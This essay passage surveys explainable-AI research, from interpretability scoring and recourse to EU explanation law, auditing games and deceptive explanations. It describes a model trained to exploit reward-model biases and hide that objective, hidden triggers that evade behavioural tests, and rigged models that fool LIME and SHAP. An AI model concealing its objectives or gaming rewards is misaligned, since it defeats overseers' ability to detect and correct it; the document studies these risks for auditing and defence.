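*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that any circuit is trivially an interpretation of itself, though not a useful one. That interpretation is perfectly accurate, so accuracy can't be the only goal. Researchers need a way to decide how much accuracy to give up for an account that people can follow.

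In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi collect criteria that philosophers of science have proposed for choosing between theories, and apply them to methods in mechanistic interpretability. Accuracy is the probability that an explanation gives to the data it was made to fit. Fruitfulness is the probability it gives to data that the researchers didn't have at the time, so the simplified bracket models were accurate but not very fruitful. To combine accuracy with simplicity, they use the score

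$$\log(\text{accuracy})-\text{complexity}$$

and call an explanation hard to vary if no small change to it would raise the score.

Suppose one account of a network takes 1,000 bits to write down and another takes 1,300. On some set of data, the shorter account leaves 500 bits of the network's behaviour unexplained and the longer one leaves 100. Their scores are −1,500 and −1,400, so the longer account is better. With a tenth as much data, the scores would be about −1,050 and −1,310, and the shorter account would be better. Extra detail is worth having only if there is enough behaviour for it to explain, which is one reason a good account of a single prompt may be a bad account of the whole model.

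The result also depends on how researchers measure simplicity. With sparse autoencoders, they usually count the features in use, so an explanation with three features counts as simpler than one with five. But specifying three features from a dictionary of a million takes about 60 bits, while specifying five from a dictionary of a thousand takes about 50. Counting features encourages larger dictionaries of narrower features. According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, measuring description length instead gave researchers a principled way to choose the dictionary's size and avoided splitting features unnecessarily.

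They rate circuits highly for accuracy and for tracing causes step by step, but poorly for fruitfulness and for unifying different phenomena. Researchers usually explain one task at a time and seldom ask how its circuit relates to others in the same network. Sparse autoencoders are only partly successful at identifying causes. These ratings involve judgement and reflect what researchers using a method tend to value, so a particular circuit may be much better or worse than the method's rating suggests.

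Ayonrinde and Jaburi are most optimistic about compact proofs, which use an explanation of a network to prove a mathematical guarantee about its performance. The most direct proof runs the network on every possible input. This gives an exact answer, but it takes far too long for most networks and doesn't show how they work. If an explanation correctly identifies structure in the network, a proof can use that structure to skip much of the work. A wrong explanation leads to a weaker guarantee or a longer proof, so researchers can measure the effect of its distortions. They have produced compact proofs for small models, but nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees for much larger ones.

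## Matching a simplification to its purpose

How accurate an explanation needs to be depends on what someone wants to do with it. The small lending model refuses an applicant with sufficient income, high debt and an unfavoured postcode (1, 0, 0). Either low debt or a favoured postcode would have brought approval. Suppose the lender's letter mentions only the debt. This is good advice, because most people can pay off a debt more easily than they can move house. But it is a poor account of the model, because the applicant can't tell from it that the same income and debt would have been enough in a favoured postcode.

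| What the person wants | What they need to know | Is "your debt was too high" enough? |
|---|---|---|
| To get the loan next time | A change they can make that will work | Yes, if paying off the debt has no bad side effects |
| To understand the refusal | That high debt and the postcode together led to it | No |
| To challenge the refusal as unfair | That the postcode counted | No |
| To find faults in the model | How it treats postcodes across many applicants | No |

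### Advice that works and explanations that inform

Recourse is advice on how to reverse a decision. Wachter and colleagues wanted counterfactual explanations to provide recourse and to help people understand and contest decisions. Sullivan argues that these purposes can conflict. If an applicant's gender made the biggest difference to a decision, an explanation has to mention gender, but recourse has to leave it out because the applicant can't act on it. Leaving it out is legitimate as long as the applicant knows they are reading advice and not the reason for the decision. For this reason, Sullivan and Philippe Verreault-Julien have proposed calling recourse a recommendation.

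To understand a decision, a person needs to know how an explanation represents the black-box model, which Sullivan calls the model-model question. To get good advice about recourse, they also need to know how the model's features relate to the world, which is a model-world question. An explanation of the model can treat income and savings as independent because a programmer can change either input without changing the other, but an applicant usually can't do this with their actual income and savings.

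For example, suppose a lender adds an applicant's income $I$ to four times their savings $S$, both in thousands of pounds, and approves anyone who scores at least 60. An applicant with an income of £30,000 and savings of £5,000 scores 50. With savings fixed, they would need an income of £40,000. That is exactly true of the model. But if this applicant saves 15p of every extra pound they earn, then

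$$S=5+0.15\,(I-30)$$

and an income of £36,250 is enough, because their savings rise to about £5,940. The original advice asked for £3,750 more than they needed. It could also ask for too little. If the better-paid job requires a £2,000 course, and the applicant pays for it out of savings and saves nothing extra, an income of £40,000 gives a score of only 52 and a second refusal.

The savings equation is a very small structural causal model, which is a set of equations for how each quantity responds when another changes. Sullivan argues that recourse needs such a model, at least an idealized one, and that most recourse methods fail because they don't aim for one. The 15p figure is a fact about the applicant's life, so testing the lender's model would not reveal it.

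That standard is hard to meet, since complete causal models of people's finances don't exist. Sullivan is more hopeful about methods that work with uncertain causal knowledge. If the lender knows only that applicants save between 5p and 25p of each extra pound, with every rate in between equally likely, it can work out that a rise of about £8,100 would be enough for 95% of them. Sullivan thinks a probabilistic rule like this is unsuitable for someone who wants the actual reason for a decision, but it suits recourse much better, because people are used to acting on advice that will probably work.

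Researchers can also test recourse methods against the wrong purpose. Sullivan points out that several studies judged their methods, sometimes in comparison with LIME, by how well users understood the model's boundary between approval and refusal. They should have asked whether users could carry out the advice. One explanation could in principle serve both purposes, but it would have to be right about both the model and the world. Sullivan doesn't expect this to happen often when the main reason for a decision is something a person can't change.

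A lender can avoid much of the difficulty by writing two paragraphs instead of one. For the applicant (1, 0, 0), the lender would explain in the first that high debt and the postcode together led to the refusal, and that changing either would have reversed it. In the second, the lender would recommend paying off the debt.

### When the model misrepresents the world

Even perfect recourse can get the applicant a loan without making them any more likely to repay it. Moving to a favoured postcode would have this effect. The fault then lies in the lender's model, which is itself a simplified and partly false picture of who repays, rather than in the explanation.

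In *Do ML models represent their targets?*, Sullivan applies the theory of idealization to the models themselves and argues that a model can teach us about something without resembling it. Sullivan is replying to philosophers who worry that a neural network can't teach us about a disease because it doesn't resemble the disease. A well-known network for detecting skin cancer, for instance, works on images shrunk to 299 by 299 pixels and stored as lists of colour values. Inverting a photograph's colours also makes it look less like its subject, but anyone who knows about the inversion can learn the same things from it. Schelling's segregation model is informative in the same way, although it resembles no real city.

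Sullivan proposes instead that a model fails to help people understand the world when its idealizations fail. Idealizations can enter at every stage, including choosing the network, preparing the data, training the model and using it on unfamiliar cases. Sullivan says, for example, that a simple, fully connected network assumes that its inputs are causally independent. This seems too strong, since such a network can learn that debt matters only when income is sufficient. But it does not represent that a change in someone's income tends to change their debt, and recourse depends on facts of this kind.

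Sullivan does not fully explain when these idealizations fail and leaves that question to later work. Sullivan treats passing such a test as necessary but not sufficient for understanding. Without outside evidence linking a model to the world, the model shows only how something might work.

Learning about the world from a network therefore takes two steps. An explanation method has to identify what the network relies on, and then someone has to establish what that reveals about the world. Suppose a skin-cancer network has learned that photographs containing a ruler are more likely to show a melanoma, because doctors tend to measure moles that worry them. An explanation that highlights the ruler is accurate about the network. It would be very useful to a developer, but it wouldn't help a doctor who hopes to learn what melanomas look like. A less faithful explanation that highlighted the mole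 would please the doctor but hide the network's reliance on rulers.

### What European law requires

People who want to contest a decision need to know how it was actually made. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

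In the case, an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found that she wasn't creditworthy enough. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and refused to reveal more because of trade secrets. According to the Vienna court that referred the case, the information she received, including a score, suggested very good credit, while the actual profiling had treated her as unable to pay even €10 a month. The explanation therefore contradicted the profiling rather than simplifying it.

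The Court of Justice held that she had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The right is mainly meant to let people give their own view of a decision and contest it, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons for it. The explanation must also be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The law therefore requires a simplification that is true to what the company did.

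Checking that an explanation is true takes more information than most people could use. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought the company should disclose the formula, the values it had assigned to the customer, and a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company that wants to protect trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. This division of labour is sensible because the customer gets an account short enough to use, and someone with more time and expertise can compare it with the real procedure.

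The press release adds that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result, which seems to support counterfactual explanations. The letter that mentions only debt would probably still be inadequate, because people must also be able to understand which of their personal data the company used, and how. An applicant who never learns that the postcode counted can't object to its use. A surrogate that names the wrong one of two correlated features would also fail, however often its outputs match the model's, because it describes a procedure that nobody applied.

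Some lawyers would put less weight on how the model worked. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) argues that AI decisions should be justifiable rather than explainable, and notes that courts don't usually try to reconstruct in detail how someone reached a result. This standard works for a dispute about whether a lender was entitled to refuse a loan. But a lender could cite high debt to justify refusing almost anyone, including a person it actually refused for another reason, so a justification can't replace an account of the procedure that produced the decision.

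*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) credits the legal scholars Edwards and Veale with the point that an accurate list of influences is not a meaningful explanation if the person can't use it to contest, correct or object. It adds that someone in India may be reading the explanation in a second language on a basic phone. A lender could therefore send an applicant three exact SHAP scores and still not give a meaningful explanation.

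The EU's AI Act separately gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The right covers decisions based on the output of most high-risk systems, if the decisions have legal or similarly serious effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes that systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

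Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so Article 86 should matter most when a human official makes the final decision with the help of an AI system. Article 86 is also worded more loosely, and an account of a decision's "main elements" could leave out a factor that made a small difference to most people and a large difference to one. The consumer organisation BEUC is campaigning for the GDPR standard to carry over to Article 86. Its *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that an explanation should contain enough for people to recognise a possible violation of their rights and complain about it. No court ruling BEUC cites has yet applied that standard to Article 86.

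It is also unclear whether people can use Article 86 yet. According to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an amending law postponed the main duties for systems such as credit scoring from August 2026 to December 2027. Article 86 isn't in the postponed part, so on its face it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the right depends on a system being classified as high-risk, and the postponed part includes the section that classifies systems this way, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*.

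### Explanations as tools for auditors

An auditor looking for faults in a model doesn't need advice, and can tolerate a misleading explanation if it leads to a test that exposes the mistake. Researchers use auditing games to study how well explanation tools help auditors find faults. In these games, one team trains a model to have a hidden flaw and another tries to find it.

In a prominent auditing game in 2025, Anthropic trained a language model to exploit biases in the scoring system used in its training, and to conceal that it was doing so. One supposed bias was that recipes scored higher if they included chocolate, even where it didn't belong. Four teams investigated the model without being told what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the hidden objective, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not. Some of the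 successful teams used sparse autoencoders, but teams could also search the training data and question the model, so the result doesn't show how much the autoencoders contributed. Later that year, Anthropic had an AI agent play the same game. It succeeded in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when another agent pooled the findings of many investigations.

These auditing games are especially useful because somebody knows what the flaw is, but a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arises by itself. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanation tools that had helped in auditing games would also help with naturally occurring behaviour.

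They first needed a supply of such behaviour, so they built a system of AI agents to find it:

1. Run a language model on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collect 30 responses to each.
2. Have a second model read the responses and flag anything unexpected.
3. Have an agent edit the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measure how often the behaviour occurs after each edit.
4. Have an independent judge assess how well these experiments support the proposed explanation.

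In one case, Google's model Gemma 3 27B had to explain a short program containing a function called randomNum. The function took two numbers named "max" and "min", and for the values 10 and 2 it returned whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. The names caused the error, since Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses with the original names but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the two numbers "a" and "b".

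Karvonen and colleagues then gave another AI model, the predictor, the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. An edit counted as making a difference if it changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as making none if the change was at most 15. In some cases the predictor had only the conversation and the edit, while in others it could also use one of three tools for reading the target model's activations: sparse autoencoders, a network that describes activations in ordinary language, or a model trained to answer questions about them.

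None of the tools improved the predictions overall, for either target model or with predictors from any of the three companies. An overnight attempt to find better prompts and settings didn't change this. The tools helped with some predictions, but these were offset by cases where they left out the relevant information or misled the predictor.

The tools' ordinary-language descriptions suggest why. They nearly always mentioned both the behaviour and what the edit would change. But for edits that did change the behaviour, the descriptions explicitly stated the causal link only 0.6% of the time. They showed what the model was representing without identifying which parts affected the behaviour. That may be enough in an auditing game, where an unexpected topic gives an investigator something to pursue, but it is much less useful for predicting whether a particular edit will change the behaviour.

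The experiment doesn't show that looking inside models is useless. It excluded methods that change activations, because a predictor using them could have come close to running the experiment instead of predicting its result. The two target models were also fairly small.

### Is success in use the right standard?

Karvonen and colleagues judge an explanation by whether it helps someone predict what a model will do when the input changes. They argue that the true causes of a model's behaviour are usually unknown, so nobody can check an explanation against them directly. They often find their own system's explanations compelling, but they don't treat even these as the truth. They base every score on measured changes in behaviour.

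Rudin, who objects to any explanation that is sometimes wrong without warning, would call this too lenient. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would too, since they want an explanation to match the network's intermediate steps as well as its outputs. By their standard, the finding about "max" and "min" is at best the start of an explanation, because it doesn't describe how the names led Gemma to the wrong answer.

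These views are closer than they seem, because the predictive standard already requires one kind of accuracy. An explanation that reliably predicts the effect of changing an input must correctly identify which inputs make a difference.

Still, good predictions don't guarantee a good explanation, because a yes-or-no answer can be right without giving a reason. Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to predict whether an edit would change their own behaviour. The models improved substantially, even on prompts from a source they hadn't trained on. Training models to explain their behaviour in their own words produced weaker, mixed results.

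Behavioural tests also cover only the situations that someone thinks to try. If a model had a hidden objective that affected its answers only after a certain date, or only when it had control of a real bank account, an explanation could predict its behaviour in every test and still miss the objective. Auditors worried about such an objective need an accurate account of the model's internal workings, if they can get one. For ordinary debugging, predictive success is a reasonable and cheaper standard. A complete investigation by Karvonen and colleagues' system cost about one or two dollars.

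How well a tool works in an audit would be a bad standard for judging the explanations it gives the public. If nine out of ten reasons it suggests are wrong, an auditor loses some time, but nine out of ten refused applicants would be given a false reason for their refusal.

### Methods that disagree

Different explanation methods often give different answers about the same decision, a problem Sullivan lists among the main criticisms of the field. For a survey published in 2022, Satyapriya Krishna and co-authors interviewed 25 data scientists, 84% of whom had come across conflicting explanations in their everyday work. When practitioners had to choose between such explanations, most relied on rough habits, such as trusting a favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

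In a 2023 talk, whose abstract appears in the Central New York Humanities Corridor's *Explainable AI, Disagreement, and Idealization*, Fleisher proposed treating each method as producing an idealized model of the black-box model, and argued that this would "partially alleviate" the problem. Two idealizations of the same target can differ without contradicting each other if they represent different aspects of it. For example, a road map and a geological map of the same county can both be accurate even though they have almost nothing in common.

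For the applicant (1, 0, 0), one counterfactual method might show that lower debt would have brought approval, and another that a different postcode would have. Both are true. SHAP's positive score for income is also compatible with a minimal sufficient reason that leaves income out, because the score describes an average effect, while the sufficient reason describes what guaranteed this refusal. The methods appear to conflict mainly because people read all their results as answers to one vague question, "What was important?"

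But this can't explain away every disagreement. If one run of LIME gives debt a large weight and another run with the same settings gives it almost none, the two weights are estimates of the same quantity, and at least one is badly wrong. Similarly, if one explanation implies that the applicant would have got the loan with a favoured postcode and another implies that they wouldn't, one of them is wrong. The lender can run its model on (1, 0, 1), see that it approves the loan, and discard the explanation that implied a refusal.

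This suggests sorting disagreements by what each explanation implies about the model's output for a particular input. If the implications are compatible, the explanations may simply be about different things. If they are incompatible, running the model on that input tests them. Sometimes an explanation implies nothing definite about any input other than the one it explains, as Günther and colleagues showed for SHAP scores on very flexible models. Such an explanation can't conflict with any other, but that doesn't make it a better one.

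### Using several explanations at once

If no single method captures everything that matters, people could use several. Sullivan suggests treating LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations as a case of multiple-model idealization. Chemists, for example, use two kinds of molecular model with incompatible assumptions. Valence bond models assign electrons to bonds between pairs of atoms, while molecular orbital models spread them over the whole molecule. No single explanation method would then have to identify every difference-maker, so the test for each could be less demanding. Different users could also receive explanations suited to their purposes.

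Using several explanation methods might also protect against manipulation. In the attacks that Sullivan cites, models rigged against LIME didn't fool SHAP, but those rigged against SHAP did affect LIME, so agreement between the two isn't much reassurance. Suppose each method misses a hidden feature 20% of the time. Both would miss it only 4% of the time if their failures were independent, but 20% of the time if they always failed together. LIME and SHAP both work by switching features on and off, so their failures are unlikely to be independent. A counterfactual search or a direct test of the model would be a better second check.

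Sullivan acknowledges that the proposal lacks a rule for combining explanations that conflict. Averaging them won't work; for the curve $x^2-x$ from earlier, the average of the SHAP score of −0.6 and the slope of +1 is +0.2, which doesn't describe anything about the model.

Voting on the order of importance can fail too. Suppose three methods rank the applicant's features like this:

| Method | Most important | Second | Least important |
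|---|---|---|---|
| A | income | debt | postcode |
| B | debt | postcode | income |
| C | postcode | income | debt |

Two of the three methods rank income above debt, two rank debt above postcode, and two rank postcode above income, so the majority ranking is circular. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in the 1950s that with three or more options, no method of combining rankings, including majority voting, can satisfy a short list of conditions that most people would consider fair. Chemists don't face this difficulty because they choose the model that long experience has shown to suit each problem, instead of combining models by averaging or voting.

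Extra explanations may not help users. Sullivan points to evidence that several explanations can confuse and overload people, and concludes that multiple-model idealization may be of little use except where engineers audit models. Engineers can run an experiment when explanations disagree, but an applicant given a list of SHAP scores, two counterfactuals and a sufficient reason would have to work out which of them mattered.

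If the lender spares the applicant that work by choosing one explanation, it can also choose what to leave out. For the applicant (1, 0, 0), it could truthfully report the debt, never mention the postcode, and defend its choice as one legitimate idealization among several. Scientists can rarely get away with this for long, because rivals with other models will point out the omission, but the applicant hears only from the lender. A regulator could limit this freedom by requiring lenders to choose a method for each purpose before they see its results for any applicant. That wouldn't stop a lender from choosing a method that tends to leave postcodes out, so the regulator would also need to run the model itself.

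## When a simplification misleads its users

A lender that blames a refusal on debt without mentioning the applicant's postcode may be telling the truth, but the applicant can still conclude that the postcode didn't count. The explanation could be called incomplete, misleading or deceptive, and each charge needs different evidence. An explanation is incomplete if it omits something that affected the decision, which an auditor can check by running the model. It is misleading if its readers are likely to draw a false conclusion that matters for what they want to do, and showing this takes a study of readers. It is deceptive, in the everyday sense, if its providers want readers to draw that conclusion or knowingly let them, which only evidence about the providers can establish.

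Nearly every explanation worth reading is incomplete, so incompleteness alone is no fault.

### Does deception need intent?

Researchers disagree about when a misleading explanation counts as deception. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a classification of deception by language models, includes misleading behaviour that serves no goal, such as post hoc rationalizations. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) reserves the word "lie" for information that the system knows to be false. It considers two broader uses of the word but adopts neither. One would make every after-the-fact explanation a lie, because the system did not use that explanation to make its decision. The other would make a minimal explanation a lie by omission if it stays short by relying on the listener's false beliefs.

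Tekkesinoglu (2026), in *When Explanations Deceive*, argues that explanations can deceive unintentionally, because of a method's limits or human biases, or intentionally, through fabrication, concealment or manipulation. There is a grey area between the two, in which people know a method's limits and ignore or exploit them.

An accurate explanation that leads to a false inference is a good test of these categories. The letter that mentions only the debt is one example, because people who hear one reason often assume it is the only one. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) calls this pragmatic distortion, where a technically true statement misleads through framing, selective emphasis or what listeners will infer from it.

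Three lenders could send that letter for different reasons. At the first, the software stops at the first change that would reverse the decision, and nobody has noticed what it leaves out. At the second, an engineer has reported that the software regularly omits the postcode, but managers keep using it because a replacement would cost money. At the third, a manager chooses to cite the debt because mentioning the postcode would prompt a complaint. In Tekkesinoglu's scheme, the first case is unintentional deception, the second falls in the grey area, and the third is concealment.

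The applicant ends up with the same false belief whether or not the company meant to mislead, so a rule against misleading explanations shouldn't depend on proof of intent. Intent matters more for deciding whom to blame and what to do about it. "Unintentional deception" seems a harsh name for an honest mistake, and "misleading" describes the letter just as well. It is usually easier to establish what a company knows than what it intends. After a customer has complained about the missing postcode, a company that keeps sending the same letter can no longer plead ignorance.

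Measuring an explanation doesn't settle whether it misleads, either. In *Deceptive AI Explanations*, Schneider, Meske and Vlachos (2020) score an explanation by how much its feature weights differ from those of a trusted method, but they concede that people might consider an explanation that differs merely inaccurate or simplified.

### Models built to hide what they use

In 2020, Dylan Slack and co-authors showed that someone could deliberately build a model that discriminated on real data while LIME and SHAP attributed its decisions to harmless features. As Carmichael and Scheirer explain in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2023), LIME and SHAP learn about a model by running it on altered inputs, many of which look nothing like real cases. The rigged model applies a discriminatory rule to inputs that look real and a harmless rule to the rest. On real data, its decisions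 matched the discriminatory rule almost perfectly.

A rough calculation shows why this works. Suppose an application has ten features and an explanation method resets each with probability one half. Of the 1,024 equally likely patterns of resets, only 11 reset at most one feature. If every variant with two or more resets looks artificial, about 99% of the method's evidence comes from inputs on which the model applies its harmless rule. LIME gives nearby variants more weight, but that would help only if it gave the others almost none.

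The attack exploits unrealistic inputs, like the twenty-year-olds with thirty years of employment in SHAP's averages. Several defences therefore make the altered inputs more realistic. Carmichael and Scheirer report that drawing on people similar to the applicant makes SHAP less vulnerable to the attack, though it is unclear how the resulting explanations otherwise compare with those of ordinary SHAP. A version of LIME that avoids impossible combinations also helps, but experts must write the constraints by hand and the data must be in discrete categories.

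Carmichael and Scheirer leave the explanation method alone and look for signs of rigging. The auditor collects real cases, runs the model on them and uses its decisions as a picture of normal behaviour. For each altered input, the auditor then finds the most similar real cases and computes

$$s=\frac{d_{\text{other}}}{d_{\text{other}}+d_{\text{same}}}$$

where $d_{\text{same}}$ is the typical distance to neighbours that got the same decision as the altered input, and $d_{\text{other}}$ is the typical distance to neighbours that got a different one. If the neighbours with the same decision are 4 units away and those with a different decision are only 1 unit away, the score is 0.2. A low score means that the model treated the input unlike the real cases it most resembles.

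Comparing the scores of real and altered inputs can reveal that a model is rigged, and flagging individual inputs helps to undo the rigging's effect on the explanation. On real datasets, Carmichael and Scheirer detected the attack and recovered the features it hid from LIME and SHAP. The method needs a good supply of real cases. A model that isn't rigged can also produce low scores where its decisions change abruptly, so a single low score is a reason for an auditor to look further.

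*SHLIME* (2025) repeated the original attack and tried a combination of LIME and SHAP as a defence, although both depend on artificial inputs.

A company could also falsify its explanations without changing its model. Schneider and colleagues prove that no detector can catch every such falsehood without outside knowledge. If a system consistently calls cats dogs and dogs cats, and explains each answer to match, nobody who lacks independent knowledge of cats and dogs can detect the swap. Hiding a feature is riskier, because two inputs that differ only in that feature but get different decisions prove that it matters. In the small lending model, two such inputs differ only in postcode. They would expose any lender that denied using postcodes, but an applicant who sees only their own letter cannot find them.

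Schneider and colleagues also trained networks to spot doctored explanations of a text classifier. When the tampering was slight, accuracy rarely exceeded 60%, where guessing would give 50%. Beyond a certain amount of tampering, it passed 90%. Training these detectors requires examples already labelled as honest or doctored, which a regulator is unlikely to have. For cases without such labels, they trained 35 imitations of the model on its published decisions, then checked whether the company's explanations differed from the imitations' explanations by more than those differed from one another.

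Because that check squares the differences, it catches one large omission more easily than several small ones. Leaving out a feature with an average weight of 2 adds 4 to the total, while leaving out two features with an average weight of 1 each adds only 2. A lender that relied on several stand-ins for race would therefore be harder to catch than one that used race directly.

### Picking the most agreeable account

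A company can hide discrimination without rigging its model or falsifying an explanation. In fairwashing, it builds a surrogate that looks fair and presents it as an account of a model that isn't. This can involve little loss of fidelity. Lakkaraju and Bastani designed a bail model to use race and gender, and rules that left both out matched it almost as well as rules that mentioned them. Schneider and colleagues cite this 2019 work as early evidence that people can trust a misleading explanation if its outputs closely match the model's.

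Explanation hacking is simpler still. The provider generates several explanations and publishes the one it likes best. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, trace the opportunity to the disagreement problem, the fact that a single decision can have many explanations. Suppose a lender has ten to choose from, and each independently has a 20% chance of leaving out the postcode. The chance that at least one leaves it out is

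$$1-0.8^{10}\approx 89\%$$

So extra explanation methods help an auditor who reads all the results, but they also help a lender that has to publish only one.

### Can an audit certify a fair procedure?

Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argue that post hoc methods with access only to a model's inputs and outputs are "structurally incapable" of certifying that its procedure is fair. In their example, two loan applicants differ only in a protected attribute, such as race. Both get the loan, so a check on outcomes would reveal no problem, but the model counts debt more heavily against one of them.

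Their definition of fairness therefore concerns explanations. For people who are alike in all relevant features $x$, the distribution of explanations $E$ should not depend on the protected group $A$:

$$P(E(X)\in\cdot\mid X_{\text{rel}}=x,\,A=a)=P(E(X)\in\cdot\mid X_{\text{rel}}=x,\,A=b)$$

The argument for the limit generalizes the attack on LIME and SHAP. Given an unfair model and a fair one, a developer can build a third that agrees with the unfair model on real applicants and with the fair model on every input the auditor will try. The auditor then gets the fair model's explanations, even though real applicants get the unfair model's decisions.

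The conclusion assumes that the rigged model can distinguish the auditor's inputs from real ones. This is plausible for LIME and SHAP, which generate strange inputs in a predictable way. It is much less plausible when an auditor submits applications that are indistinguishable from customers'. The rigged model would then have to treat the auditor's applications unfairly too, or stop discriminating. If an auditor can test every possible input, as with twenty yes-or-no features, no untested inputs remain on which the two models could differ.

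The definition also fits the proof badly. Under the definition, a model's fairness depends only on its explanations, so two models with identical explanations for every person must be both fair or both unfair. The proof makes sense only if "unfair" refers to how the model treats real applicants, regardless of its explanations.

Popoola and Sheppard also argue, borrowing from research on cause and effect, that to know whether someone's race changed their explanation, we would have to see the same person with a different race, and the data never contain that. This is a serious problem for studying people, but a model can process the same application twice with only one entry changed. Rerunning the model cannot show how a person's race had already affected their income or postcode, or which of those features count as relevant. Deciding which features are relevant is a moral and legal question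 as much as a statistical one.

An auditor could take 300 past applications at random, change only the recorded group in each and compare the decisions. If none changed, the auditor could be 95% confident that the swap would affect fewer than 1% of applications, because if it affected 1% or more, 300 unchanged decisions would occur less than 5% of the time. This inference holds only if the model can't distinguish the altered applications from real ones, and the test covers only the direct use of group membership. The result isn't proof, but regulators also approve drugs based on samples, so a lack of proof need not rule out certification.

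The argument is most convincing against companies that control what the auditor sees. A lender, for example, could show the auditor one model and use another. It would help to compare the model's answers with the decisions real customers received. Schneider and colleagues recommend laws that guarantee auditors access to the actual model, which would also help.

### True statements, worse choices

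*Rethinking Explainable AI* (Masters, Gallagher and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the features that people like in explanations also make it easier to mislead them. Fifty participants saw maps with several routes and the travel time for each. They chose a route, saw an AI agent recommend another, usually longer one, and chose again. The premise was that a shop owner might pay for recommendations that send drivers past the shop.

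Four agents justified the recommendation in different ways:

| Agent | How it justified the route | How often people switched |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive | a long, truthful discussion of distance, terrain and traffic signals that added nothing new | over 43% |
| Contrastive | comparison only with routes that were even slower | over 43% |
| Statistical | general formulas for travel time | 15% |
| Sociable | flattery about the driver's taste | 18% |

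Of the 50 participants, 44 switched at least once. At the end, also 44 said they would install one of the agents in their car, and most of them chose the exhaustive or the contrastive one.

The contrastive agent should worry anyone who designs counterfactual explanations, because it chose accurate comparisons to make its own route look good. A lender that mentions only the debt is also choosing which alternative the applicant will think about.

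Masters and colleagues then tried an agent that still made a bad recommendation but gave no explicit explanation and listed the routes in a table ranked by speed. It changed people's minds only 10.7% of the time. The gap of more than 30 points is large, but the study added the table and ranking and removed the explanation all at once, so it's unclear which change helped most. The participants also had nothing at stake. Some may have assumed that the agent had traffic information the map didn't show, which would be a sensible reason to follow it in a real car.

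People can also fail to notice a false report when the evidence is in front of them. Schneider and colleagues recruited 200 people online and kept the 140 who seemed to be paying attention. Each participant saw 25 movie reviews, each classified as positive or negative, with supporting words highlighted. Some of the classifications shown were the reverse of the model's output. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants' agreement that the classification was correct averaged 3.74 for the unaltered reports and 3.58 for the reversed ones.

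The difference was statistically significant but tiny, considering that participants could read the reviews. It doesn't show how much the highlighting contributed, because no participants saw the reversed classifications without highlighting. Participants who skimmed the reviews might have agreed with almost any classification.

### Preferring an explanation to a faithful one

An explanation can also win people over because it matches what they already believe. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, studied explanations of why an AI system marked a product review as fake or genuine. They interviewed ten people about how they spot fakes, and heard that short, plain reviews with a mix of praise and criticism seem genuine, while long or gushing ones seem suspicious. They then had ChatGPT classify reviews and write explanations based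 on those cues. They did not design the instructions to reproduce how the classifier had reached its decision, and in a final prompt they asked for a "convincing" and "trustworthy" explanation.

The comparison was a standard method that highlights the words that most influenced a different classifier. In the main study, 166 online shoppers saw both explanations for each of six reviews and rated which was better, from −2 for the highlighting to +2 for the written explanation.

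| Quality | Average preference | Effect size (Cohen's $d$) |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 1.33 | 1.27 |
| Understandability | 1.31 | 1.29 |
| Trust | 1.22 | 1.19 |
| Decision support | 1.20 | 1.13 |
| Persuasiveness | 1.04 | 1.03 |
| Less mental effort | 0.83 | 0.66 |

Cohen's $d$ here is the average preference divided by the spread of the ratings, and researchers usually call a value above 0.8 large. The analysis treated 996 ratings from 166 people as independent, which overstates its precision, but the preference is far too strong to be explained by that alone.

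It is less clear what people were rating. Scores for satisfaction and understandability had a correlation of about 0.99, so participants may have given the same overall opinion for both. One understandability question asked which explanation made the AI's decision-making more transparent, and participants strongly favoured the one produced under instructions to set that aim aside.

Naveed and colleagues describe a "double bind" in which an explanation may be faithful to the model but useless to ordinary people, or useful to them but only loosely tied to what the model did. They propose judging explanations on both faithfulness and usefulness, and they don't claim that written explanations are better in general. Their experiment measured neither faithfulness nor whether anyone made better decisions. The system also classified all six reviews correctly, so the experiment couldn't test whether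 participants would catch a mistake.

That omission matters because the explanations used people's own rules of thumb, and those rules can be wrong. One interviewee had believed that fake reviews were long and polished, then found that they often weren't. An explanation based on that belief will sound right to people who share it, even if the system has misclassified the review.

### Testing what users can do

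Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, propose testing understanding by what people can do. They rule out self-reports because these can't distinguish a sense of understanding from actual understanding. Psychologists found the same problem when people who had to draw and explain how everyday objects worked turned out to know less than they had thought.

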